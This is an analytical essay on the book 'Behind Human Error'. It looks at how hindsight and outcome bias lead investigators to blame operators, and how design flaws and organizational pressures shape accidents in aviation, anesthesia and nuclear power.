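# "Behind Human Error" by David D. Woods and Co-authors, and the Critique of Blaming Operators

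## The book and its claim about "human error"

*Behind Human Error* (1994), by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, argues that "human error" is a judgment people make about someone's actions after they know the outcome. It also argues that if an accident investigation stops at that judgment, the design flaws and organizational pressures that shaped those actions stay in place for the next person. The book covers accidents in aviation, medicine, nuclear power and other fields where skilled people run hazardous technology. The patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality lists a 2017 reissue as a classic.

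### Two editions, five authors

The book began as a report commissioned by the Crew System Ergonomics Information Analysis Center, a US Department of Defense body at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. Its four original authors belonged to the same laboratory at Ohio State University. David Woods, who co-founded it, had spent fifteen years studying how people work in cockpits and control rooms. Leila Johannesen, an engineer and psychologist, worked on software that helps space controllers manage faults. Richard Cook was a practicing anesthesiologist who had earlier designed operating-room monitors. Nadine Sarter studied how airline pilots cope with automated cockpits.

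The monograph became hard to find, and according to the acknowledgments in the second edition of *Behind Human Error*, people in the safety field kept asking for an updated version. Ashgate published that edition in 2010, with Sidney Dekker as a new co-author. Dekker had earned his doctorate at Ohio State and, according to the publisher's page for the book, was a professor in Brisbane who also flew the Boeing 737 part-time.

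The second edition of *Behind Human Error*, published in 2010, expands the 1994 report from six chapters to sixteen. It keeps the older material on thinking under pressure, clumsy computer technology and hindsight, and adds chapters on complexity, sociological theories of accidents, resilience engineering (the study of how organizations adapt to events they did not plan for), and balancing accountability with learning. The list of premises grew from fourteen to fifteen and now opens with the statement that "human error" is an attribution made after the fact. The 1994 report argued for this but did not list it as a separate premise.

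### The "human error problem"

By the early 1990s many people in industry thought they had proof that humans were the weak point of complex systems. Woods and colleagues cite three surveys of anesthesia incidents, published between 1984 and 1992, that attributed 70 to 75% of the incidents to people. Boeing's 1993 figure for aviation crews was over 70%.

If people account for about three incidents in four, the reasoning went, then people are the unreliable component, and safety comes from changing them or shrinking their part in the work. So organizations enforced standard procedures, got rid of culprits and handed tasks to machines. They also more closely policed practitioners, the people who do the skilled work, such as pilots, anesthetists or plant operators. A commentator in the magazine *Aerospace* wrote in November 1992 that cockpit automation for a new European military aircraft would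 help other industries eliminate disasters like Chernobyl. Dekker later named this outlook in *The Bad Apple Theory*, a chapter of a field guide to human error. The theory holds that complex systems would be fine if not for a few unreliable people in them.

Woods and colleagues object that this reasoning assumes the work stays the same when a machine takes over part of it or when managers add pressure. They also doubt that the percentages are enough to support it. A large hazardous system nearly always has a pilot, a nurse or an operator close to the final event, so investigators can usually find someone to name. They tend to start from the bad result and work backward until they reach a person whose action looks wrong. Going further back is hard because they would have to reconstruct what that person saw and thought. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had also pointed out that "human error"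 rates in incident reports count only the errors that nobody caught in time.

The 70% is therefore partly a measure of where investigators stopped looking, though this doesn't show that the surveyors miscounted. The surveys also start from incidents, so they don't count the occasions when a practitioner noticed a fault and no incident followed. We can't use such a figure to work out how much safer a plant would be with fewer people in it.

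### After Three Mile Island

The research behind the book grew quickly after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted in March 1979. Planners in the nuclear industry had prepared for big equipment failures, but the accident came from a series of small failures combined with the operators' mistaken reading of the plant. Engineers, psychologists and regulators then met to argue about the human part in such events, starting with a "clambake" conference that John Senders and Ann Crichton-Harris organized in Maine in 1980.

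*Behind Human Error* is largely a synthesis of what came out of those meetings, and it acknowledges its sources. It takes from Rasmussen the principle that an error should be the start of an investigation, and the advice to study normal work instead of treating error as a separate subject. The British psychologist James Reason supplied the model of how hidden flaws combine into disasters. Erik Hollnagel, another psychologist, kept reminding Woods and his co-authors that "human error" is only a label. Reason said in a comment on the publisher's page that many of the book's ideas had appeared before in relative isolation and gained force from being put together. That seems right, and it means the book's claims rest mostly on other people's studies and on accident reports, along with the team's own fieldwork in cockpits and operating rooms.

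In 1994, Woods and his co-authors wrote that fifteen years of work had made "remarkably little impact" on industries, engineering groups or regulators.

### Two judgments in one verdict

According to Woods and colleagues, anyone who attributes an accident to human error is making two judgments, either of which can be wrong. The first is that the person's performance just before the event was plainly flawed, and the second is that this performance led directly to the bad result.

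The book gives a short example from astronomy of a doubtful verdict on performance. In 1796 Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, dismissed his assistant David Kinnebrook because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. They were timing when a star crossed a wire in the Greenwich telescope, which required an observer to combine what he saw in the telescope with what he heard from a pendulum clock. *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) reports that they differed by 800 milliseconds. Friedrich Bessel, a Prussian astronomer, later compared observers and found wide differences among them. According to *Decoding time from space*, a review of research on such timing tasks, each observer had a constant bias, which Bessel thought was independent of training. Maskelyne had wrongly assumed that two competent observers would agree. Astronomy eventually improved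 through better instruments and methods.

The Greenwich case is a good illustration but weak evidence. Woods and colleagues took the standard version of the story from the historian E. G. Boring. Green (2025), in *A Vitious Way of Observing*, points out that Boring relied entirely on the report of Maskelyne, the man who did the firing. Because there was no accident at Greenwich, the case also bears only on whether the performance was flawed, and cannot show what goes wrong when people decide that one action "led directly" to a disaster.

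### Sharp end, blunt end and latent failures

*Behind Human Error* uses Reason's vocabulary. The sharp end of a system is the people in direct contact with the hazardous process, such as pilots, surgeons and control-room operators. The blunt end is the managers, designers, suppliers and regulators who set the resources and constraints under which the sharp end works. A latent failure is a flaw already present in the system that does harm only when something else triggers it. At Three Mile Island, a maintenance mistake had left the emergency water supply unavailable, which did no harm until the plant needed the water. In the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the latent failure was a vulnerable seal on the booster rocket, and the trigger was the decision to launch in cold weather.

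The 1994 report examines one case in detail. In May 1983 an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 flying from Miami to Nassau lost oil pressure in all three engines. Two stopped in flight, and the third failed at about the time the crew landed safely. The night before, mechanics had replaced each engine's master chip detector, a part that picks up signs of wear. The new detectors had no O-rings, the seals that keep oil from leaking out.

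It is easy to blame human error here, because the work card listed fitting new seals as a step and the mechanics initialed it. But the detectors they normally used came from the foreman's cabinet with new seals already on, so initialing had become a formality. That night the cabinet was empty, and the mechanics got detectors from the stockroom instead. These had no seals and came in semi-transparent packets with a tag marking them as serviceable. The mechanics installed them in poor light, largely by feel. They then ran the engines to check for leaks, as the procedure required, but the card gave no duration, and their usual run was too short for a leak to show.

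After eight earlier incidents involving these parts at Eastern, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concluded that the individual mechanics were at fault and the airline's maintenance procedures were not. Eastern's engineering director reasoned that the procedures must be sound because other carriers used essentially the same ones without the same shutdowns. This argument had some merit, but a comparison of written procedures could easily miss an unwritten habit like the foreman's cabinet. When a mistake keeps recurring at one airline, there is at least as much reason to examine the airline as its mechanics.

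In the latent failure model, each contributor to an accident is necessary and none is sufficient, so the mechanics' omission was one of several causes of the engine failures. Nothing would have happened if the mechanics had looked for the seals. The aircraft would probably also have reached Nassau without trouble if the cabinet had been full, the stockroom parts had had seals, or the card had given a time for the leak check. In the part of its second edition called *Complex Systems Failure*, *Behind Human Error* states that what people label "human error" is "never the cause of an accident". This is true if it means that a practitioner's action is never the sole cause, but it contradicts the book's own model if it means that the action is never a cause at all.

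### Good processes that end badly

The word "error" can refer to a bad result or to a bad way of working, and Woods and colleagues think much of the confusion in the field comes from mixing up the two. They call a bad result, such as a crash or an injured patient, an outcome failure. A process defect is a departure from a stated standard for handling a problem, whatever the result.

The connection between process and outcome is loose. A physician may assess a trauma victim's injuries correctly and plan and carry out the right treatment, but the patient may still do badly because the injuries were too severe. A defective process can also end well. *Behind Human Error* gives the hypothetical example of a pilot who makes a mode error, an action that suits one setting of a device but is taken while the device is in another. Uncorrected, the mistake would end in disaster within minutes, but the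 pilot notices unexpected instrument readings, corrects the setting and flies on safely.

*Behind Human Error* therefore argues that anyone who calls an action erroneous should say which standard it departed from. Otherwise people judge the action by its bad result, and hindsight bias, the tendency to overstate how foreseeable an outcome was once one knows it, makes the action look worse than it was.

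Their own vocabulary does not quite meet this demand. To avoid implying that they have found a cause, they prefer Hollnagel's term "erroneous action", which he defined as an action that fails to produce the expected result or produces an unwanted consequence. But this defines an action by its outcome, so read literally, it would cover the physician's correct treatment if the physician expected the patient to recover.

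### Where the authors draw the line

The 1994 text grants that some assessments and actions are clearly erroneous, but it also says that for scientists and investigators there is, "in a real sense", no such thing as human error. These statements are compatible because the text denies only that practitioners' mistakes form a single kind of behavior, which an analyst could count and which would have one kind of cure.

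*Behind Human Error* gives the example of two switches, A and B, that operators keep confusing. "The operator pressed the wrong switch" is a true description, and an investigator could stop there. Further investigation might reveal a slip, in which the operator meant to press the right switch but hit the one next to it, or a mode error, in which the operator had lost track of what the switch did in the current setting. Moving the switches apart could help with a slip but would do little for a mode error, where the operator needs a clearer display of the setting. This is what the slogan that error is the starting point of an investigation, not its end, means in practice. Investigators who follow it examine the operator's action further, on the assumption of local rationality, which holds that people act reasonably given what they know, attend to and are trying to achieve at the time.

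*Behind Human Error* applies the same rule to the blunt end, which includes designers and managers. It warns readers not to take it as a case for blaming these people instead of operators. They also work with limited knowledge, deadlines and conflicting goals, and stopping at "designer error" explains no more than stopping at "operator error".

The 1994 report opens with a parable about how far back an investigator should go and who is responsible for the result. A man enters the wrong number and his machine blows up. Most people blame him, until some "reputedly enlightened" people arrive and blame the organization. The managers and designers protest that they could not have known the consequences and had budgets to meet. When a small voice adds that their accusers have the benefit of hindsight, the enlightened people do not know what to say.

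## How design and organizations lead operators into error

Managers and designers seldom control the hazardous process directly. They influence it through what operators at the sharp end know, what they notice, and which goals they must trade off. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, use these three headings to analyze incidents. For example, an airline's training budget limits how much of an autopilot's behavior its pilots have practiced handling, and a display's layout affects how much effort it takes to notice a change.

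Local rationality links these influences to what people do. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people can't fully work through most real problems, so they rely on simplified methods that are usually good enough. Woods and colleagues ask investigators to find where such a method broke down.

Cook and Woods give the case of an elderly patient with heart trouble who needed emergency surgery to remove a blood clot from an arm. The anesthetist seems to have believed that the patient had too much fluid in the bloodstream, which is common in heart failure. There was probably too little, because a diuretic and very high blood sugar had made the patient lose a lot of urine. A drug for high blood pressure then lowered the pressure much further than the anesthetist intended. The patient had a heart attack around the time of the operation but survived, and the heart attack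 might well have happened anyway. Other anesthetists thought the signs should have led the anesthetist to question how much fluid the patient had. But given the mistaken belief, it made sense to treat the high pressure and hold back on fluid. Telling this anesthetist to be more careful would do little to correct that belief.

No single case can refute the assumption of local rationality, because a persistent analyst can find a reason for almost any action. An analyst's explanation is more convincing when independent evidence supports the reason, such as other people making the same mistake with the same equipment.

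### A schedule with nobody to spare

The main example of conflicting goals in "Behind Human Error" took place one weekend at a large hospital. An anesthetist in charge of three residents (doctors in training) had five emergency operations waiting, one of them in another building. Surgeons complained that their cases were becoming more urgent, and a nurse insisted that her case go first. The hospital was also a major trauma center, so the team had to be able to start a large emergency operation within ten minutes, and the general rule was to keep an anesthetist free for this. The anesthetist in charge broke that rule and committed everyone, including herself, for about an hour.

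She had good reasons. There was no trauma alert, it was fairly early in the day, and most trauma patients arrived in the late evening or early morning. Finishing the waiting operations would free her staff before then.

No trauma patient came, and the team finished all five operations. The staff thought the episode was typical, and nobody called it an error. Woods and colleagues ask whether it would have become one if a trauma patient had arrived during that hour. They also ask whether keeping a team member free would have been the error if a waiting patient had got worse.

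Trauma cases that needed immediate surgery came in once or twice a week. If they were spread evenly, the chance of one arriving in any given hour would be about 1%, which seems a reasonable risk to take once. But if the hospital had an hour with nobody free every weekend, a trauma patient would arrive during one of those hours about once every two or three years. The anesthetist couldn't do much about that, because the hospital set weekend staffing. As long as everyone regarded the situation as normal, no manager had to decide openly whether the risk was acceptable.

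Critics of such decisions often say that safety should come first. Woods and colleagues reply that the safest course is to give no anesthetic at all. In this case the advice would not have settled her decision, because either choice put some patient at risk. Airports can create a similar conflict by de-icing aircraft before they join the queue for takeoff. The fluid loses its effect while the crew waits, but going back for more means a longer wait.

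### The Strasbourg crash

On the evening of January 20, 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The FAA's account of the crash, *Airbus A320-111*, explains how the pilots set a descent on the autopilot. They could choose either an angle in degrees or a rate in feet per minute. Both modes used the same knob and small window, and pushing the knob switched between them. In angle mode, "-3.3" meant a descent of 3.3 degrees. In rate mode, "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. A label near the number showed which mode was active.

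The captain had told the co-pilot that the approach called for 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute. The crew appears to have entered 33 to set the angle while the autopilot was in descent-rate mode, which would be a mode error.

The two settings produce very different descent rates. At an assumed approach speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree slope is a descent of about 850 feet per minute. The A320 was flying faster, at 190 knots when it hit the mountain. At that speed, the same slope is about 1,100 feet per minute, a third of the actual rate. The descent lasted about 45 seconds.

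Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the course, because they had changed their planned approach late to avoid a delay and the controller's guidance had then brought them in too far left. The captain had about 160 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot about 60. Seconds before impact the captain said they would have to watch the descent, but the co-pilot was calling out their position relative to the course, which probably drew the captain's attention back to it. The pilots also communicated poorly and left out callouts that the procedures required.

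The mode error is not certain. The French commission of investigation kept three hypotheses open in the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993). In two of them, the crew was mistaken about the mode or the value. In the third, the crew made the right selection and a faulty control panel corrupted it. The FAA gives the commission's wording as "quite probable" for a mistake by the crew and "very improbable" for the fault. The commission found many errors of this type in A320 training, and some in service, which is a better reason to favor a mistake by the crew than the rarity of the panel fault. The fault was known to occur about once in a million flight hours, but fatal crashes are rare too, so its rarity alone isn't a reason to dismiss it.

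The commission was "totally unable to demonstrate" a direct link between the cockpit layout and the accident. It still concluded, in a passage reproduced in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, that the design of these controls could have contributed. Woods and colleagues, who relied on sources from 1992, also hedged, writing that the crew "apparently" made a mode error.

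They report that British Airways had earlier had a similar incident. Its pilots thought they had set a descent angle when the A320 was in the mode for descent rate, but a ground proximity warning sounded and they climbed away. Another airline had two such incidents on record. Air Inter had not fitted the warning system. It had tried an early version in 1976 and 1977 and found too many false alarms, and French rules did not require the system, although about 95% of the world's comparable aircraft had one. A warning might not have come in time at Strasbourg, but decisions that managers and regulators had made years before made what seems to have been the same mistake more dangerous at Air Inter.

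Training also mattered. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission rated Air Inter's A320 course among the best in the world, but thought it spent too little time on ordinary use of the automation. The course included only four approaches of the general kind flown at Strasbourg. Some other airlines had banned the angle mode rather than teach it.

### Pilots in the simulator

Sarter and Woods studied how airline pilots handled automated cockpits, using surveys and simulated flights. In their summary of the results, Woods and colleagues write that pilots easily lost track of what the automation was doing when they were busy. They missed mode changes that the system made without a direct command. The flight computer offered at least five ways to change altitude, but pilots tended to become proficient in only some of the available modes. They also had knowledge from training that they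 couldn't apply in flight. When air traffic controllers changed instructions quickly, pilots tended to switch from complex modes to simpler ones, a move they called "escaping".

This kind of indirect mode change contributed to an earlier crash, at Bangalore in 1990. According to Woods and colleagues, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was already within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. At that distance, the selection also switched the autopilot into a descent mode that was wrong for the approach. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, with the engines at idle.

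Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, add that crews generally discovered such misunderstandings from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays. They might notice, for instance, that the plane had flown through the altitude where it should have leveled off. By then it can be too late, especially close to the ground.

These findings show that trained pilots lose track of modes under pressure, which makes it hard to treat the Strasbourg crew as unusually careless. But they don't establish how common the problem is on an ordinary flight, because they don't include how often it happened and the researchers had built difficult events into the flights.

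### Why the flaws stay hidden

The people who build and buy these designs don't notice the trouble they cause, partly because practitioners are good at coping. Woods and colleagues describe a computer-controlled device that delivered blood-pressure and heart-rate drugs during heart surgery. When someone set it up wrongly, it could deliver a drug while the physicians thought it was off, and its small display gave them little sign of this. Alarms were most frequent as patients came off the heart-lung machine, when the physicians were busiest. In each incident, the physicians treated the sudden change in the patient and prevented any harm, without realizing that the device was responsible. No injury therefore prompted a closer look at the device.

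People also change how they work to avoid a device's weak points. In another operating-room study, physicians kept a flexible new monitoring system in one layout and ignored many of its options. British Airways' training captains had devised their own lessons to prevent the A320 mix-up. Captain C. Seaman, the airline's head of safety, said the industry was using human adaptability to make up for a shortfall in the system. Woods and Sarter heard similar comments from training managers, one of which they paraphrase as "The most important thing to learn is when to click it off." The A320 pilots Seaman met were reluctant to admit that the cockpit might have a shortcoming.

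When operators work around a badly designed device, the one who eventually fails looks worse, because colleagues have managed with the same equipment. Cook, Woods and McDonald examined every incident over six months in one anesthesia service. When an awkward computer device had played a part, the hospital's reviewers rarely considered its interface. They concentrated on the individuals and their need to work around the problem. The study covered only one service, and the researchers specialized in such interfaces, so they may have been readier than others to see a design problem. Still, if reviewers don't consider the interface, the hospital will have no record of how often it contributes to incidents.

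A successful workaround can also mean that a flaw is too minor to justify the cost of a redesign. Woods and colleagues answer that many workarounds work only in familiar conditions. They fail when several things go wrong at once, which is also when a mistake is most likely to hurt someone.

### What a reconstructed case can prove

The Strasbourg commission worked for 22 months with flight data and a cockpit voice recording but could not establish what the captain did with the knob. Most investigators have less evidence. Woods and colleagues concede that they had unusually detailed information about what practitioners saw and did in their own hospital cases.

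A good reconstruction can show how a design could lead a competent person into a mistake, but not whether a better display would have prevented the accident or how many crews used the same display without trouble. Comparing mistakes across different displays would help, but according to the Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission, nobody had systematically applied its design criteria to other types of aircraft. The Strasbourg case, the training errors and the earlier incidents together make it likely that this display encouraged this mistake, though they don't establish that the display caused the crash.

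### Does this only move the blame?

The argument may seem to replace operator error with designer error, since someone designed the display. Y. Benoist, Airbus's director of flight safety, rejected that conclusion in 1992, saying that no amount of human engineering would work if the pilot did not want to read what was in front of him. He was right that the cockpit showed the active mode. But pilots in the simulator missed mode changes because they were busy, and there is no reason to think they didn't want to read the display.

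Woods and colleagues reply to the objection by treating designers as practitioners at the sharp end of their own system, whose mistakes need the same analysis as operators' mistakes. Designers may not know how a device changes the work, or may never hear about the trouble it causes. In one study, designers made many choices simply because their software tools made those choices easy. Designers also told Woods and Sarter about suppliers' standard parts, time pressure and the need to match earlier models.

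This reply is consistent, but it gives investigators no rule for when to stop. They can trace a designer's choices to a budget, and the budget to a market. Reason, whose model of latent failures the book uses, later worried that the search for remote causes could go too far. Tight budgets and imperfect training exist in nearly every organization, including those that have no accidents, so I think finding them behind a crash explains little.

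Woods and colleagues offer a partial safeguard. In their account, an organizational factor matters only through its effect on the people at the sharp end, so an investigator should be able to trace that effect. The evidence connects Air Inter's habit of fast descents and strict punctuality to the crash through the airline's rejection of the ground proximity warning, but not through any hurry on the flight itself. Fast descents set off more false alarms, which helped to explain why the airline had rejected the warning. The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission found that the flight was a minute or two early, and nothing on the voice recording suggested that saving time had played a significant role.

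How much evidence is enough also depends on how it will be used. The commission made some recommendations on points it could not confirm, on the principle that doubt should benefit safety, and said it was not trying to apportion blame. Later A320 displays show "-3300" in rate mode, which is hard to confuse with "-3.3". That change was worth making on evidence far too weak to hold a designer responsible for 87 deaths. A more expensive remedy, such as another anesthetist every weekend, would need a better estimate of the harm it would prevent.

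## How knowing the outcome distorts blame

Accident investigators know how events turned out, but the people involved did not know how they would. Woods and colleagues call this knowledge the greatest obstacle to judging human performance in complex systems. They often use "hindsight bias" for two effects that psychologists measure separately. In the narrow sense, hindsight bias affects only how probable the outcome seems to have been. Outcome bias leads people to judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly. For example, someone could accept that an operation carried an 8% risk of death and still think worse of the surgeon because the patient died.

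### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the first effect in a 1975 paper. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of that paper, describes how students in Israel read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each passage had four possible outcomes. One group of students learned no outcome. Four other groups each read that a different outcome had happened, so most of them received false information. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

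Students who read no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome students read about also affected which facts they considered relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read of a British victory rated this fact 5.8, and those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.1. An accident investigator may likewise give too much weight to the one warning sign that fits the crash.

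Fischhoff conceded that a higher estimate isn't necessarily a mistake, because people can learn from an outcome. A Gurkha victory might show that the climate had hurt the British more than a reader would have guessed. His next two experiments are therefore more relevant to blame. He asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, or as other people who didn't know it had answered. In both cases, they overestimated how likely the outcome would have seemed. A reviewer who says "I would have seen it coming" is making the same kind of estimate.

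The effect is fairly small on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to roughly a third of a standard deviation. The effect also varied with people's familiarity with the task. Later attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, in which Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The bias is probably real, but these figures are a poor guide to its size in an accident inquiry.

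The experiments also can't show that a particular person is biased. Woods and colleagues write that hindsight bias is "virtually always present" when someone claims that something should have been obvious. Fischhoff's data don't support a claim that strong, since about 30% of the students who were told an outcome rated it no more likely than the average for students who weren't told. The book gives the example of a telephone outage at an AT&T facility in New York in September 1991. An executive at MCI, a competitor, said on television that the staff had ignored alarms and that the matter came down to "common sense and attention to detail". Woods and colleagues attribute his opinion to hindsight, and they cite a federal inquiry that they read as implicating the facility's management. He may have been wrong, but as a competitor he had reasons other than hindsight to criticize AT&T.

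### Outcome bias

To isolate the second effect, researchers have to tell people everything relevant that the decision maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, did this with 20 students and a set of medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the thinking behind this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). Their ratings averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

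Each student rated both versions. Many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than the case description said. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with bets that depended on a fair roulette wheel, and people still judged the decision to bet as better when the bet won. In a further experiment, participants also predicted the physician's future competence. Their predictions were about 3 points lower on a 100-point scale after a bad outcome, even though they knew that other hospital staff had done the operation. The effect is small, but managers make the same kind of prediction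 when they dismiss someone after an accident.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had decided, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. These effects are large, but they come from a single scenario. People approved of the decision less after a failure, though their average rating was still on the "correct" side of the scale.

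Most of these participants, unlike Baron and Hershey's students, thought they should take the outcome into account. Only 44 said they should not, and even they gave higher ratings after a success. If most people think it is right to consider the outcome, telling them that they have done so won't change their verdict.

Skilled practitioners also judge care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which a patient had suffered a temporary or permanent injury under anesthesia. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate"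 ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

Woods and colleagues overstate this result. They write that the reviewers consistently rated care as substandard when the outcome was bad and as up to standard when it was neutral. Caplan and his co-authors found a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs, and the patient had suffered an injury in both versions of every case. The ratings may also have been partly reasonable, since a reviewer with only a written case might suspect that a permanent injury meant a longer delay than the case mentioned. Baron and Hershey's roulette wheel leaves much less room for that explanation, so their experiments are better evidence of a bias, though the anesthesia study better shows that it could matter in practice.

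### What helps

In experiments that Woods and colleagues cite, telling people to ignore the outcome, or explaining hindsight bias and asking them to guard against it, seemed to do little to reduce the bias. Strongly discrediting the report of the outcome can work, but accident investigators can't use this method because they know the accident happened. The most successful method was to have people explain how each of the other possible outcomes could have happened, or list reasons for and against each one.

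After the Strasbourg crash, for example, an investigator might have tried to explain how the same steep descent could have ended harmlessly. The British Airways crew who made a similar mistake climbed away after a ground proximity warning, so the exercise would draw attention to the Strasbourg aircraft's lack of a warning system as well as to the captain's use of the knob. Woods and colleagues think this research has implications for accident analysis, but they cite no trial of the method in a real investigation.

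These experiments dealt with hindsight bias. To counter outcome bias, Baron and Hershey suggest reconsidering the decision from the decision maker's point of view at the time. Aiyer and colleagues mention a 2016 study in which people showed less outcome bias after researchers drew their attention to the decision maker's intentions.

### Why the search stops at the operator

Hindsight is one of four reasons the last chapter of the 1994 report gives for why accidents are so often blamed on human error. Two others, which also help explain the 70% figures, are that an operator is nearly always close to the event and that investigators find it hard to trace causes further back. Operators often also have formal responsibility for safety, which makes them even easier to blame.

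A final reason people blame operators is, paradoxically, that operators are so good at their work. Accidents in these systems are rare, and researchers who studied flight operations on aircraft carriers thought they should have been much more common. But the public credits the good record to the system's design rather than the operators. It comes to expect no failures, so when an accident happens, it seems that someone must have made a safe system fail. This explanation is plausible, though Woods and colleagues support it with studies of operators, not research on what the public thinks.

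In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook give an example from American military aviation in the 1940s, where the search for a cause ended at the nearest person who could have acted differently. Investigators blamed pilots for a series of crashes because other pilots flew the aircraft successfully. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones published studies of how pilots read instruments and used controls. They found that some layouts led pilots to misread a dial or move the wrong control relatively often, especially when busy.

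The two groups reached different answers partly because they compared the crashes with different things. People usually explain an event by what set it apart from a case in which it did not happen. After an ordinary house fire, they name the dropped cigarette as the cause and treat the oxygen as background. But if a fire breaks out in a laboratory that was supposed to exclude oxygen, they name the oxygen. Similarly, the pilot is the obvious difference when an investigator compares a crash with safe landings of the same aircraft, but comparing one cockpit with another draws attention to the layout.

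According to Woods and colleagues, the choice of comparison depends on the purpose of the inquiry. A court that must decide who pays for the damage will look for a responsible party, whereas an engineer will look for something to change. Whatever comparison investigators choose, they still need evidence that the factor they name made a difference. Fitts and Jones had such evidence for the layouts. It would help if investigators stated their comparison in accident reports, since readers often take a finding made for one purpose and use it for another.

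### When a bad outcome is evidence

The 1994 report says that information about the outcome is "actually irrelevant" to judging the process behind it, and cites Baron and Hershey, whose position was more qualified. They agreed that an outcome cannot make a decision better or worse after the fact, but added that people judging the decision can infer something from the outcome about what the decision maker knew, if they have no better source. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle has been lost may reasonably start by suspecting a bad decision.

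The book's claim holds when the reviewer already knows the whole process. For example, a reviewer who knows the staffing, the waiting operations and the usual arrival times of trauma patients can judge the anesthetist's decision to commit her entire weekend team for an hour. If a trauma patient had arrived during that hour, the reviewer would have learned almost nothing more about her decision.

Reviewers often know much less than that. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients receive poor care, and that harm follows in 10% of those cases and in 2% of the cases where care is good. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 receive poor care and 10 of them are harmed, while 900 receive good care and 18 of them are harmed. So 10 of the 28 harmed patients, or about 36%, received poor care. Knowing that a patient was harmed therefore raises the chance that the care was poor from 10% to about 36%. This is a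 good reason to look more closely at the case, but nearly two-thirds of the harmed patients received good care.

Repeated harm is stronger evidence of a poor process. With the same numbers, the chance that a process is poor rises to about 74% if it leads to harm on two separate occasions. This supports the earlier criticism of the FAA's verdict on Eastern Air Lines. Eight incidents with the same engine parts were strong evidence of a poor process, but the process they shared was the airline's way of doing maintenance.

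Hershey and Baron returned to the question in a 1992 article on when judgment by outcomes is justified. In a 1995 reply, *Judgment by Outcomes*, Raanan Lipshitz reports their criticism that research on such judgments had failed to establish a bias. He accuses them of a probabilistic form of a familiar fallacy, reasoning that because bad processes tend to cause harm and harm occurred, the process was probably bad. That conclusion would be wrong in the hospital example, where the process was still probably good. But the calculation avoids the fallacy because it includes how common poor processes are and how often good ones end in harm.

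But investigators seldom know those rates. They can also count the outcome twice. An investigator who read the records knowing about the crash, and found the warning signs obvious, should not then treat the crash as further evidence of carelessness.

### The neutral observer test

Reviewers who set the outcome aside need another standard. Written procedures are the usual choice, but many are too vague. One senior anesthesiologist described his institution's policy on emergency Caesareans by saying, "Our policy is to do the right thing." Similarly, if a rule forbids starting an anesthetic until the patient is "properly prepared", the anesthetist has to decide what that means.

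A departure from procedure can also be wise. In one of their simulator studies, Sarter and Woods designed the scenario so that crews who followed the standard fuel procedure would lose an engine. One flight engineer learned that a fuel gauge was out of service and, as a precaution, fed fuel to the engines in a non-standard way. This avoided all the trouble the researchers had planned, yet if error is judged against the procedure, he was the one who made an error.

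"Behind Human Error" favors the neutral observer test, which De Keyser and Woods described in 1990. Reviewers take practitioners with similar experience through the case without revealing how it ended. At each stage, the reviewers ask them what they think is happening, what might happen next and what they would do. If the original practitioner's actions fall within the range of answers, there is little reason to single that person out.

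It is difficult to keep the observers neutral. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, Hugh and Dekker point out that it is hard to hide the outcome from expert witnesses. The request for a review itself suggests that something went wrong. Mixing in similar cases that ended well would help. Observers also disagree with each other. In *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, Cooper reports a study in which pairs of reviewers independently examined the same anesthesia claims. When the injury was temporary, they agreed only slightly on whether the care had been appropriate, so one or two observers are too few.

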